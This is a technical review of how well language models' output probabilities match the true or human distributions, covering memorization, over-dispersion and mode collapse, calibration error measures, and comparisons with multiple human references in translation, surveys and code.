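LeBrun and colleagues ran the most direct test of the common summary, "overconfident near training examples, underconfident elsewhere", by training GPT2-medium repeatedly on the same million sentences. They sorted training and test sentences separately into 50 groups by true probability and computed each group's average error after every pass. Around the fifth pass, the average error on training sentences reached zero in all the groups at almost the same time. The model still underestimated the probabilities of test sentences, rare ones by more than common ones.

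This supports "underconfident elsewhere", but only if "elsewhere" means valid sentences the model has not trained on. The model gave ill-formed strings too much probability. The support for "overconfident near training examples" is much weaker. The model gave training sentences the right probability, though this was more than it gave equally likely unseen sentences. The experiment also did not measure paraphrases of training sentences, so it did not test whether the model is overconfident near them.

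LeBrun and colleagues describe the training error as converging to zero and report no overestimate in later passes. But the training loss keeps pushing probabilities toward the frequencies in the dataset. If a sentence with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁸ occurs once among the million training sentences, its frequency is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, let this process run much further. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every string has the same true probability, 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, and no string contains any information about another. They measured memorization as the number of bits a model saves in encoding its training strings. For these strings, this equals the error above, computed with base-2 logarithms and summed over the training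 set.

The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. If it divided the same capacity among four times as many strings, it would still assign each one, on a geometric average, 2¹⁷⁶ times its correct probability. The model would therefore be overconfident on its training examples, with the extra probability taken from unseen strings that are just as likely.

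Random strings are an extreme case, because a model can lower its loss on them only by memorizing. The training was also unusually long, with a million steps of 2,048 strings each, or about 2,000 passes over a dataset of a million strings. Still, the capacity figure suggests that more passes in the 2022 experiment could have raised the probabilities of training sentences well above their correct values. Even GPT2-small, with about 110 million parameters, would have room for roughly 400 bits per training sentence, and a sentence with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ takes only 60 bits to store.

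Overconfidence on training text should be much weaker after ordinary pretraining. When Morris and colleagues switched to web text, memorization of individual passages declined as the dataset outgrew the model's capacity. They predict that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the loss on an average training passage is practically indistinguishable from the loss on an unseen one. The effect is more likely when a large model is fine-tuned on a small dataset for many epochs.

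### When the error changes sign

Skobelev and colleagues used two artificial languages to test whether the whole next-token distribution is too narrow or too wide. For each language, they trained 100 small GPTs at each of 100 dataset sizes. Training repeatedly at each size let them estimate the variance, squared bias and alignment terms of the collision ratio separately.

Simple counting provides a useful comparison. Suppose that, instead of training a network, one estimates the probabilities for an input by counting n random outputs. The expected collision ratio is then

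$$1 + \frac{K - 1}{n}$$

where K, the effective number of choices, is one divided by the target's collision probability. For the shop sentence K is 3.3, so ten translations give an expected ratio of 1.23 and a hundred give 1.02. Counting is never too wide on average. A network can be, because it starts with a distribution of its own and shares parameters across contexts.

The first language has 1,024 tokens, and the probability of each token depends on the 16 before it through a fixed random formula that a small GPT can represent exactly. The median context has 177 effective choices. The models began with random parameters, so their probabilities were close to even, and the average collision ratio before training was 0.24. After training on the smallest datasets, about 32,000 sequences, the models' distributions were still too wide. At most of the larger sizes, up to a million sequences,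 they were too narrow. A modest amount of data thus moved the models away from their nearly even starting distributions, but chance variation in each sample then made them favour some tokens too strongly.

For the second language, which has 50,000 tokens, the researchers first trained each model to concentrate on 32 common tokens, which gave an average ratio of 5.2 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the ratio was still 4.5. Variance between training runs added about 3.9 to it and the alignment term was negative, so the ratio did not stay high simply because the models kept their initial preference. The alignment term raised the ratio only for datasets of roughly 2,300 to 21,500 sequences, and it never accounted for more than 31% of the excess.

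Skobelev and colleagues point out that comparing the two languages does not isolate the effect of the starting distribution, because the model sizes and the languages themselves also differ. But the results for the first language alone show that the sign of the error can change with the amount of data.

### Why a model can look too wide and too narrow

LeBrun and colleagues concluded that models spread probability too evenly, while most of the models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on their first language were too narrow. These results appear to conflict partly because random error in a model's probabilities affects the two studies' measures in opposite ways.

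Random error in a model's probabilities makes its next-token distributions too narrow and also makes it underestimate the probability of held-out sentences. Suppose two words are equally likely at some position in a sentence, but the model gives one of them 0.7 and the other 0.3, with chance deciding which. Over many such positions, each word's average probability is correct. But the collision probability is 0.58 instead of 0.50, a ratio of 1.16, so the model looks too narrow. The average log error is half of log 1.4 plus half of log 0.6, or −0.087. Over 20 such positions the errors add up to −1.74, so a typical sentence gets about 18% of its correct probability.

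Random error between valid words cannot explain the probability that models give to ill-formed strings, so there must also be leakage. But the collision ratio is not very sensitive to leakage. If a model takes 5% of the probability from every plausible token and scatters it over thousands of bad ones, the ratio falls by only about 10%. Random error can easily raise the ratio by more than that, making the model look too narrow even though it also gives bad tokens too much probability. Models that underestimate the probability of held-out text may therefore have mode collapse, over-dispersion, or both.

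### How far artificial languages resemble real ones

LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than English. One sampled sentence mentions a woman and "her husband, elizabeth bailey". The language also clearly differs from real web text, since GPT2-medium had a perplexity of 25 on the artificial language it was trained to model and 133 on real web sentences. The generator and most of the trained models had the same kind of architecture, which made the task easier than modelling English in one respect, so the errors on real text could be larger. The researchers found the same pattern of errors when they replaced the generator with a pretrained GPT2-medium fine-tuned on web text.

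A language with known probabilities can come from a grammar instead of a neural network. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, derived a grammar with 2.5 million probabilistic rules from 500,000 sentences of books and used it to generate 7.5 million sentences. After a single pass through the training data, a GPT-2-style model with 12.7 million parameters had a perplexity of 192.8, only 5% above the lowest possible value of 183.1. Its log probabilities accounted for 97% of the variation in the true ones. But the 5% gap compounds with each token, so at 13 tokens, about the average sentence length in the corpus, the model gives a typical sentence only about half its true probability.

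The grammar also misses some of the regularities that make the next word easier to predict in real text. When Jumelet and Zuidema trained the same architecture on the original book sentences, it reached a perplexity of 115, even with far less data.

Some of the errors are visible in natural language even when the true probabilities are unknown, because certain outputs are wrong under any plausible target distribution. *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2022) reports that translation models give high probability to unreasonably short outputs. No translator would produce an empty translation, for example, so these probabilities are too high.

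Scale is the larger uncertainty, because the largest model in any of these experiments is GPT2-large, which dates from 2019. The small difference between GPT2-small and GPT2-medium gives little basis for predicting how a current model would perform, especially since pretraining on real text reduced the error more than a thirtyfold increase in artificial data did.

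## Checking token and sequence probabilities against several references

With real text, researchers see the target distribution only through samples. To check a model, they collect several valid outputs for each input and compare the model's probabilities with them, first for tokens and then for whole outputs. They need to check whole outputs because token errors too small to notice can compound into large errors over a sentence.

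### Where to get several valid outputs

The most direct way to get several references is to commission them. Ott and colleagues had ten translators each produce new translations of 500 English sentences, in French and in German. Ten references are enough to show the common outputs but not to estimate their frequencies well, and they can miss rarer outputs. If ten people translated the shop sentence, there would be a 35% chance that none of them wrote D. Most checks therefore average over many inputs.

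The instructions given to writers can also bias the sample. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) compared human variety across four datasets and described how each was produced. For one dataset, of simplified sentences, writers were told to use varied kinds of rewriting. For another, of dialogues, they were told to avoid short replies such as "Sure", so a model that produces "Sure" as often as people do would look wrong against those references. Some of these writers also wrote several replies to the same dialogue and could deliberately make them differ. A third dataset came from a Reddit forum where writers could read one another's stories before posting their own.

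Some inputs recur in the data, which can provide many references without anyone having to collect more. Ott and colleagues found one sentence from parliamentary records, "(The President cut off the speaker)", almost 800 times in their English–French training data, with 36 different translations. But inputs that recur this often are formulaic, and the model has trained on hundreds of references for them, so we can learn little from them about its behaviour on inputs with only one reference.

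Next-word guesses are easier to collect than whole outputs. Participants read the beginning of a passage and supply the next word. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) tested models on the Provo Corpus, which has about 40 guesses for each of 2,687 beginnings. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 sentence beginnings with at least 100 guesses each. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) points out that such data has low resolution. A word that 1% of people would choose is missing from a set of 40 guesses about two times in three. Guessing is also a different task from writing, because a writer already knows what the sentence is going to say.

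Machine paraphrases are the cheapest source, but they show only which outputs are valid, not how common each one is. A paraphrasing model that starts from B might return A, C and D equally often, regardless of how often people use each one, and its choice of constructions will reflect its own output probabilities. Its paraphrases can help test whether a model favours a reference over rewordings of it, but their frequencies should not serve as the target distribution.

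Whatever the source, it helps to compare people with each other before comparing them with a model. Two random groups of 20 translators of the shop sentence would differ by chance by a total variation distance of about 0.2 on average. A model with exactly the right probabilities would be only about 0.1 from a group of 40. The distance between two halves of a human sample is therefore a lenient standard, and a model that only just meets it may still have real errors.

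### What access the checks need

To score a reference, software feeds its tokens to the model one at a time and records the probability of each next token. This is easy with open models. Commercial interfaces that return log probabilities usually give them for the text the model generated, perhaps with a few alternatives at each position, which is not enough to score a different translation.

Even this limited access has become less common. Google added log probabilities to its Gemini interface in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When a user asked on Google's developer forum why newer models did not return them, the reply was that the omission was intentional for the 3.X models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log probabilities (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*).

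Access to log probabilities varies across OpenAI's models. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Requests for two or more alternative tokens per position often failed, although one user later got them from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, which covers GPT-6 models, warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

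Sampling is another way to estimate word probabilities. Ilia and Aziz draw token sequences from the model, keep only the first complete word of each, and discard samples that contain no complete word. They use the words' relative frequencies as probabilities, which combines the counts when the model can build the same word from different token sequences. The method works for single words and very short outputs, but samples of longer texts rarely match exactly.

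Hidden sampling settings can distort these frequencies. According to a user in the GPT-5.2 thread, earlier GPT-5 models rejected any top-p value other than 0.98. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to the chosen value and discards the rest. Samples drawn this way would omit some unlikely tokens, which is where leaked probability tends to go.

### Checking tokens with weighted calibration error

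Ordinary expected calibration error uses only the top token at each position. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, extended it to the whole vocabulary:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{b=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{t}\;\sum_{y:\,q_t(y)\in I_b} q_t(y)\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y=y_t]-q_t(y)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Here L is the number of positions, q_t(y) is the model's probability for token y at position t, y_t is the reference token, and I_b is the range of probabilities in bin b. Each token's error counts in proportion to its probability, as if the model chose tokens by sampling.

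Suppose each shop translation is a single token, and a model gives A its correct probability of 0.4 but splits the other 0.6 equally between two wrong tokens. Over many random references, A is right 40% of the time, so the ordinary error is zero. The weighted error is 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the model instead spreads the 0.6 evenly over 600 wrong tokens, the weighted error falls to 0.0006, although the total probability on wrong tokens is the same. The weighted error therefore reveals probability concentrated on a few wrong tokens but almost entirely misses probability spread thinly over many.

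This check needs only one reference per input because it averages over many positions, but it reveals little about any single position. Kumar and Sarawagi illustrate the check with two predictions, one of which gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and the other zero. They report errors of 0.42 and 0.50, but their formula gives 0.50 for both. Averaging also lets errors cancel. If a model gives "shop" a probability of 0.5 in some contexts where the right value is 0.7 and in equally many where it is 0.3, the model appears perfectly calibrated in that bin.

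Kumar and Sarawagi tested six translation models, five recurrent networks and an early Transformer. They gave the models the correct preceding tokens throughout, so earlier mistakes could not contribute to the weighted error, which still ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. In the English–Vietnamese model's highest-confidence bin, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82. The recurrent models were overconfident, while the Transformer was slightly underconfident, probably because its training target gave the reference token a probability of only 0.9 and spread the rest over the vocabulary.

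The end-of-sentence marker had the worst calibration. When one English–German model predicted it with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. The recurrent models gave the marker too much probability and the Transformer gave it too little. Errors on this token affect the length of every output, so its calibration is worth plotting separately.

These translation models assign attention weights to the source words at each step. The researchers' correction first lowers the end marker's probability when much of the source sentence has received little attention so far. A small network then chooses a temperature for each token, based on the token's probability and how widely the model's attention is spread. The researchers fitted the correction on 2,000 examples and left the translation model unchanged.

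For the English–Vietnamese model, the correction reduced the weighted error from 9.8% to 3.5%, only slightly better than the 3.8% from a single temperature. For the Transformer, it reduced the error from 2.9% to 1.7%, while a single temperature raised it to 5.4%. Translation quality improved by at most 0.4 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of the overlap in word sequences between two texts. These models are now obsolete, and current ones may not share their faults, but the result shows that a single temperature can fail when different tokens need different corrections.

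Ott and colleagues checked token probabilities more directly by setting word frequencies in the training data themselves. They chose ten words in the training translations and replaced each occurrence with one of two variants at a fixed rate. Samples from the trained model reproduced these rates closely, so the model had learned the proportions from single references. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial outputs at each step, produced the more common variant too often, so checking only its outputs would have made the model seem miscalibrated when the search caused the error.

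### Comparing next words with human guesses

Researchers can use human guesses of the next word to check a model's distribution at a single position instead of an average over many. Ilia and Aziz measured the total variation distance between the models' next words and the human guesses in the Provo Corpus. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) repeated the test with a newer open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

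| Compared with a group of people | Average distance | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 | Ilia and Aziz |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.64 | Ilia and Aziz |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 | Ilia and Aziz |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.76 | Ilia and Aziz |
| Another group of people | 0.44 | Groot and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.81 | Groot and colleagues |

BLOOM, with over a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, was barely closer to the human distributions, and the two chat models were further away. To show how large GPT-2's gap was, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of its distributions with human ones, and had to replace about 60% before its distances resembled those between people. GPT-2 did worst where many continuations were plausible.

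The distance does not show whether a distribution is too wide or too narrow. For base models, the evidence suggests that distributions are too wide. Jacobs and Grobol tested Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, and found that words chosen by 75% of people got a probability of only about 0.25 from the best-fitting model, with 2.8 billion parameters. They scored only the first token of each word, which can overstate a word's probability but never understate it, so the scoring method cannot explain the shortfall. Larger Pythia models ranked the human answers better. Mistral's distribution was probably too narrow, because when Groot and colleagues trained it on all the guesses, its output became more varied and its distance fell to 0.50. Training on the single word that actually followed in each passage left the distance at 0.81.

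Part of the gap between base models and human guesses may come from the guesses. Ilia and Aziz also computed ordinary calibration error against the word that actually came next. It was 0.02 for GPT-2's top word and 0.14 for the human guesses. They conclude that the ordinary measure is unreliable here because it ranks GPT-2 above people. But the results also suggest that GPT-2's top probabilities match writers' word choices better than readers' guesses do. A base model learns from writers, so some of its difference from readers may not be error. The gap is also harder to measure for rare words. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found more disagreement between models and people on low-probability words and attributed part of it to sparse human data.

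None of these comparisons includes a current commercial model. Running the Provo test on one would require only samples of its output, provided the interface does not silently discard unlikely tokens.

### Checking whole outputs

The 2018 study by Ott and colleagues is still a useful template for checking sequence probabilities, although its models are obsolete. The team trained convolutional networks on 35.5 million English–French and 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The English–French model was good for its time. Professional translators preferred its output in 46% of comparisons and the reference in 42%.

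They first sampled 10,000 French translations of each sentence and added up the model's probabilities for the distinct translations. The total averaged 24.9%, so about three quarters of the probability was on translations that never appeared in the sample. A long sentence may have millions of good translations, so this alone is not evidence of an error.

The next test is set-level calibration. For any set S of outputs, chosen without looking at the reference, the chance that the reference belongs to S should equal the total probability that the model gives the set:

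$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[y\in S]\bigr]=\sum_{y\in S} q(y\mid x)$$

For each source sentence, S was the 200 translations that beam search found, which had a combined model probability of 22.4% on average. Ott and colleagues sorted the source sentences into ten equal groups by the probability of S and counted how often the reference was in S. This frequency closely matched the model's probability for S. This test also needs only one reference per input, since it pools many inputs.

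Ott and colleagues also used the extra human translations to compute the average BLEU score between two translations of the same sentence. For French, it was 44.5 between two human translations and 28.6 between two samples from the model. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. The model's samples were less alike than the human translations, which is evidence of over-dispersion. Collision measures apply the same idea to exact matches.

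The samples were also further from what people wrote. When Ott and colleagues compared each output with the closest of ten human translations, the average BLEU score was 39.1 for 200 samples and 56.4 for 200 beam search outputs. But the samples came close to an average of 7.4 of the ten human translations, while the beam search outputs came close to only 5.0. Beam search avoided much of the badly placed probability by producing less varied translations.

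For the sentence with almost 800 training translations, the model's probabilities closely matched the frequencies of the 36 versions, so it could fit a varied distribution when the training data directly provided one. This is consistent with leakage being worse where references are scarce, but the sentence was also short and formulaic, which makes it easier to model.

The strongest evidence of leakage came from the experiment that planted copies of the source sentence in the training data. The model produced partial copies, which the training data did not contain. When planted copies were common, it also produced too many exact copies.

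The experiment also showed why a wider beam search can produce worse translations. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the true rate of copying, but after three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue copying. A wide beam keeps the unlikely first word long enough for the copy to end up more probable than genuine translations, whose probability is divided among many wordings. With copies in 1% of the training pairs, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20.

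Five years later, Giulianelli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about translation. They used the same 500 English–German sentences with their ten extra references, sampled translations from a newer Transformer, and compared how much its outputs varied with how much the human translations did. The model's translations varied less than the human ones. Sentences simplified by a fine-tuned model also varied less than human versions, while the outputs of story and dialogue models varied more. Ott's finding of over-dispersion therefore does not hold for translation models in general. The two studies used different models, training data and similarity measures, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

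More recent work on language-model translators has mostly addressed questions other than how often translators write each version. For example, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, start from the weak relation between a translation's probability and its quality, and train models such as Tower to strengthen it.

### How a model can pass these checks and still underestimate valid sentences

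Suppose a model gives each shop translation three quarters of its correct probability: 0.30, 0.225, 0.15 and 0.075. The remaining 0.25 goes to near-copies that nobody would write, such as "The shop is closed to today". This loss is about 5% per token when spread over five words and an end marker, so it would hardly show in a reliability diagram.

The set-level test can also miss the loss. If S contains the four valid translations and the near-copies, the model gives S a probability of 1 and every reference falls inside it, so the totals match even though each valid translation gets too little probability. If S contained only the four valid translations, the model would give it 0.75 while every reference still fell inside, and the test would reveal the error. Beam search selects S by the model's probabilities, so S tends to include the near-copies that hide the loss. Errors can also cancel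 between different sentences in the same group.

Sets chosen by people give a stricter test. With ten human translations per sentence, nine can form S while the tenth serves as the reference. If the model is calibrated, the share of sentences where the tenth matches one of the nine should be close to the average total probability the model assigns to S. This works for short outputs, where translators sometimes agree word for word. For longer outputs, exact matches are so rare that average overlap, as in the BLEU comparison, is more informative.

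### Common mistakes

Treating a single reference as the whole target distribution, rather than a fair sample from it, can make a worse model score better. If the reference were given a probability of 1 and everything else 0, a model that matched the translators exactly would have an average total variation distance of 0.70 on the shop sentence. The overcommitted model, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, would have a lower distance of 0.66. Cross-entropy does not have this problem because it is strictly proper.

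A related mistake is to count every departure from the reference as wrong. In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (2023), Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues counted a token in a generated summary as correct only if the reference had the same token at the same position. By that rule, "The shop is closed today" gets no words right when the reference is "Today the shop is closed". Their basic model had a token-level calibration error of 0.59 on short news summaries, and much of that probably reflects legitimate differences in wording and word order. Kumar and Sarawagi avoided the problem by feeding the model the reference's preceding words, so the positions always lined up.

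Zablotskaia and colleagues also computed the error for whole summaries, which counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly. The same model's error was only 0.0027. Exact matches are very rare and the probability of a whole summary is tiny, so accuracy and predicted probability differ very little. A model that gave a tiny probability to every summary, good or bad, would score just as well.

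Even a perfect model gives most long outputs less probability than short ones, so a low sequence probability doesn't by itself show underconfidence. People often adjust for length by averaging the log probability over the tokens, which amounts to taking the nth root of the probability of an output with n tokens. This can help to rank outputs of different lengths, but the results are no longer probabilities. For the four shop translations, with five words each, they are 0.83, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.63, which add up to almost 3.

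## Checking whether a model spreads its probability too narrowly or too widely

We can judge a model's spread by comparing how similar two of its outputs are with how similar two human outputs are. The comparison uses exact matches for short outputs and a similarity score for longer ones.

### Counting matches

Suppose that m people respond to the same input and that mₐ of them give output a. The estimated chance that two people match is the number of matching pairs divided by the number of pairs:

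$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

If ten translators of the shop sentence split 4, 3, 2 and 1 across four translations, the estimate is (12 + 6 + 2 + 0)/90 = 20/90, or 0.22. Squaring the observed shares and adding them up gives 0.30. That figure is too high because it also counts each translation paired with itself, and those ten pairs always match.

The corrected estimate is further from the true value of 0.30 in this example because the sample matches the true proportions exactly. Such a sample is more even than the average one, in which some wordings are overrepresented by chance. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the corrected estimate is 0.30 and the uncorrected one is 0.37. If 0.37 were used as the human figure, a perfect model would have a collision ratio of 0.81 and look over-dispersed.

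The corrected estimate is still noisy. Its standard deviation is about 0.09 with ten translators and 0.02 with a hundred, so many inputs are needed to judge whether a model spreads its probability too narrowly or too widely. The median ratio over inputs is safer than the mean, because dividing by a noisy number inflates the mean.

Statisticians call this a birthday estimator, and *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) lists uses ranging from cryptography to measuring diversity in biology. The number of samples it needs grows with one over the square root of the collision probability, as *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) shows. If an article had a million equally likely summaries, one would need to sample about 1,400 to expect one matching pair. Estimating entropy takes even more samples, nearly as many as there are possible outcomes, according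 to *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (2014).

Collisions come mostly from common outputs, so they are easier to estimate but insensitive to rare outputs. If a model replaced translation D with assorted gibberish, its collision ratio would fall only from 1 to 0.97.

### Three opinion surveys

Surveys suit exact matching because many people choose from the same few answers. Skobelev and colleagues used two US surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies, and the international World Values Survey. They tested two of Google's Gemma models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with at most four billion parameters. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The researchers computed the model's chance of a match directly from its probabilities for the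 letters. They required at least 60 respondents from the same demographic group for the human figure.

Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they spread their probability too narrowly on all three surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on individual answers. The smallest datasets had about ten answers, and the largest had between 1.5 and 4.7 million. Small datasets made Qwen3.5-2B worse. Its ratio on the GSS rose to 2.22 before falling, as one would expect if the model had fitted the chance preferences of a few respondents. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the ratios for all four models stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

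In the GSS, 3,000 examples amount to about eight answers per question, drawn from some 2,500 demographic groups. Few prompts can have appeared more than once, so the models must have pooled information across similar prompts. This is good evidence that training on one answer per prompt can correct how widely a model spreads its probability when the prompts are this similar.

Qwen3.5-2B started with nearly perfect ratios despite large errors. Its median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 on every survey. It varied its answers about as much as people did but put much of the probability on the wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the full datasets reduced the distance to between 0.06 and 0.11.

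These human figures include respondents whose answers were in the training data. Against respondents the researchers had not used to train the model or monitor its training, the final median ratios were 1.03 to 1.08, still close to calibrated. The test cannot detect probability assigned to text outside the listed options, because the researchers rescaled the option probabilities to add up to 1.

### Similarity in place of exact matches

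For longer outputs, one can replace exact matches with a similarity score k between 0 and 1, also called a kernel. The collision probability then becomes the average similarity of two independent outputs:

$$C_k(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim p}\,[k(y,y')]$$

Exact matching is the special case in which k is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others.

The choice of score can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model translates the shop sentence as A half the time and as D, "Today the shop is closed", the other half:

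| Similarity score | Two translators | Two model outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Share of words in common, in any order | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Share of positions with the same word | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The model is too narrow in its choice of words, since it never writes "store" or "shut", and too wide in its word order. The second row also shows that the ratio moves toward 1 when nearly everything looks similar under the score. A ratio within 10% of 1 is therefore a much weaker result with such a score than with exact matches.

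The same thing happens with real text. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics, using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists. With an embedding for meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. If similarity is one minus distance, the models' essays were on average 1.01 times as similar to each other as people's in meaning, and 1.40 times as similar in style. However, the averages include pairs of essays on different topics, which could hide a lack of variety in meaning within each topic.

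Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They compared models that had received only supervised fine-tuning with preference-tuned models, which developers train further on judgements of which outputs are better. The preference-tuned models' programs were less varied in wording and structure, but more varied when the researchers compared what the programs did and gave no credit for pairs of broken programs. Among working programs alone, the preference-tuned models again had less variety. These results don't show which models were too narrow, because they include no comparison with human programs.

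*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that common diversity measures do not reliably detect different approaches to a maths problem, whichever of four embedding models supplies the distances. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of sentences whose diversity they controlled. They advise against average pairwise distance, the most common choice, because several alternatives ranked the collections more accurately. Its accuracy also depended on the embedding model, which is a good reason to repeat any comparison with a second one, although they tested collections of 10,000 items rather than answers to a single prompt.

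Sometimes the conclusion still holds after that check. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), pairs of answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for pairs from different people. A second embedding gave 0.87 and 0.67. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which might have made them look more alike, but the gap remained after the researchers capped the length of the answers.

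### Programs written by people and by models

Skobelev and colleagues also used a similarity score to test their four models on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. They represented each program's structure as a tree, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names. To compare two programs, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other by the total number of nodes in both, then subtracted the result from one. For example, two accepted solutions to a problem about divisors had 34 nodes each and differed by two edits, so their similarity was 1 − 2/68 = 0.97.

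Each model wrote 32 programs per problem before and after fine-tuning on accepted human solutions. The code ratios below are medians over the problems that could be scored at both stages. A program parses if its Python syntax is valid.

| Model | Survey ratios before | Code ratio before | Code ratio after | Programs that parse, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05 to 2.42 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95%, 91% |
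| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43%, 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 to 2.02 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14%, 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 to 2.92 | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99%, 92% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B spread its probability too narrowly on the surveys and too widely on code, so mode collapse is not a fixed property of a model. But the code result is weak evidence, because the model writes out its reasoning first by default, and so few of its programs parsed that only 986 of 2,647 problems could be compared.

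The comparison may also have made both Qwen models seem to spread their probability too widely. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse, so faulty programs could add variety to the models' samples. The human sample could also include several revisions by the same person, which would make people look more alike than they are. The change in Gemma 3 4B, from 1.64 to 0.97, is more convincing because nearly all of its programs parsed at both stages.

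### Order and shape

A ratio below 1 does not reveal whether the extra variety consists of good outputs or gibberish. Banayeeanzade and colleagues separate the two. If V is the set of valid outputs for an input, they define

$$\mathrm{Val}(q) = \sum_{y \in V} q(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{Div}(q) = \frac{e^{H(q_V)}}{|V|}$$

Validity is the total probability of the valid outputs. Diversity is based on the entropy H of q_V, the distribution obtained by rescaling the probabilities of the valid outputs to add up to 1. Diversity is 1 when all valid outputs are equally likely. The overcommitted model in the shop sentence example has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 0.64. A model that spreads half its probability evenly over the four valid translations and the other half over gibberish has a validity of 0.5 and a diversity of 1.

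At each step, a model can fail to be order-calibrated or shape-calibrated. It is order-calibrated if it gives every valid next token at least as much probability as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of valid outputs that continue from it. For the first word of the shop sentence, a shape-calibrated model gives 0.75 to "The", which begins three translations, and 0.25 to "Today", which begins one.

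The order in which a model ranks tokens matters because common sampling methods keep the most likely tokens and discard the rest. Precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. Suppose there are three valid continuations, two starting with "The shop" and one with "The store", and the model ranks the tokens after "The" as "shop", "shops", "store". Keeping only "shop" gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 2/3, because the continuation starting with "The store" is lost. Keeping all three tokens gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/3, because "shops" is invalid. No cutoff gives a precision and recall of 1, because "shops" ranks above "store".

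To measure this trade-off in open-ended writing, the researchers built trees of continuations. From a random point in a response, they tried 100 tokens, every tenth one of the top 1,000. They repeated this at the next two steps, producing a million branches, and had the model complete each branch with its most likely tokens. A judge model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored the results for grammar, meaning and overall quality. A token counted as valid if at least one completion containing it passed. The researchers then tried every possible cutoff at each point in the tree and kept the best combinations of precision and recall.

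Even the best cutoffs involved a trade-off, which worsened from the first step to the third. In a separate test of single tokens, on a story beginning with "In", the token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", while "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to a story that the judge gave full marks.

The judge agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and errors of this size would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the model had ranked them perfectly. The validity rule may also explain part of the decline with depth, because a token at the first step passes if any of up to 10,000 completions does, while a token at the third step has only one completion. The ordering problem is probably real, given examples like "Ineeded", but these figures may overstate it.

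In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, larger models had slightly better trade-offs between precision and recall, but recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

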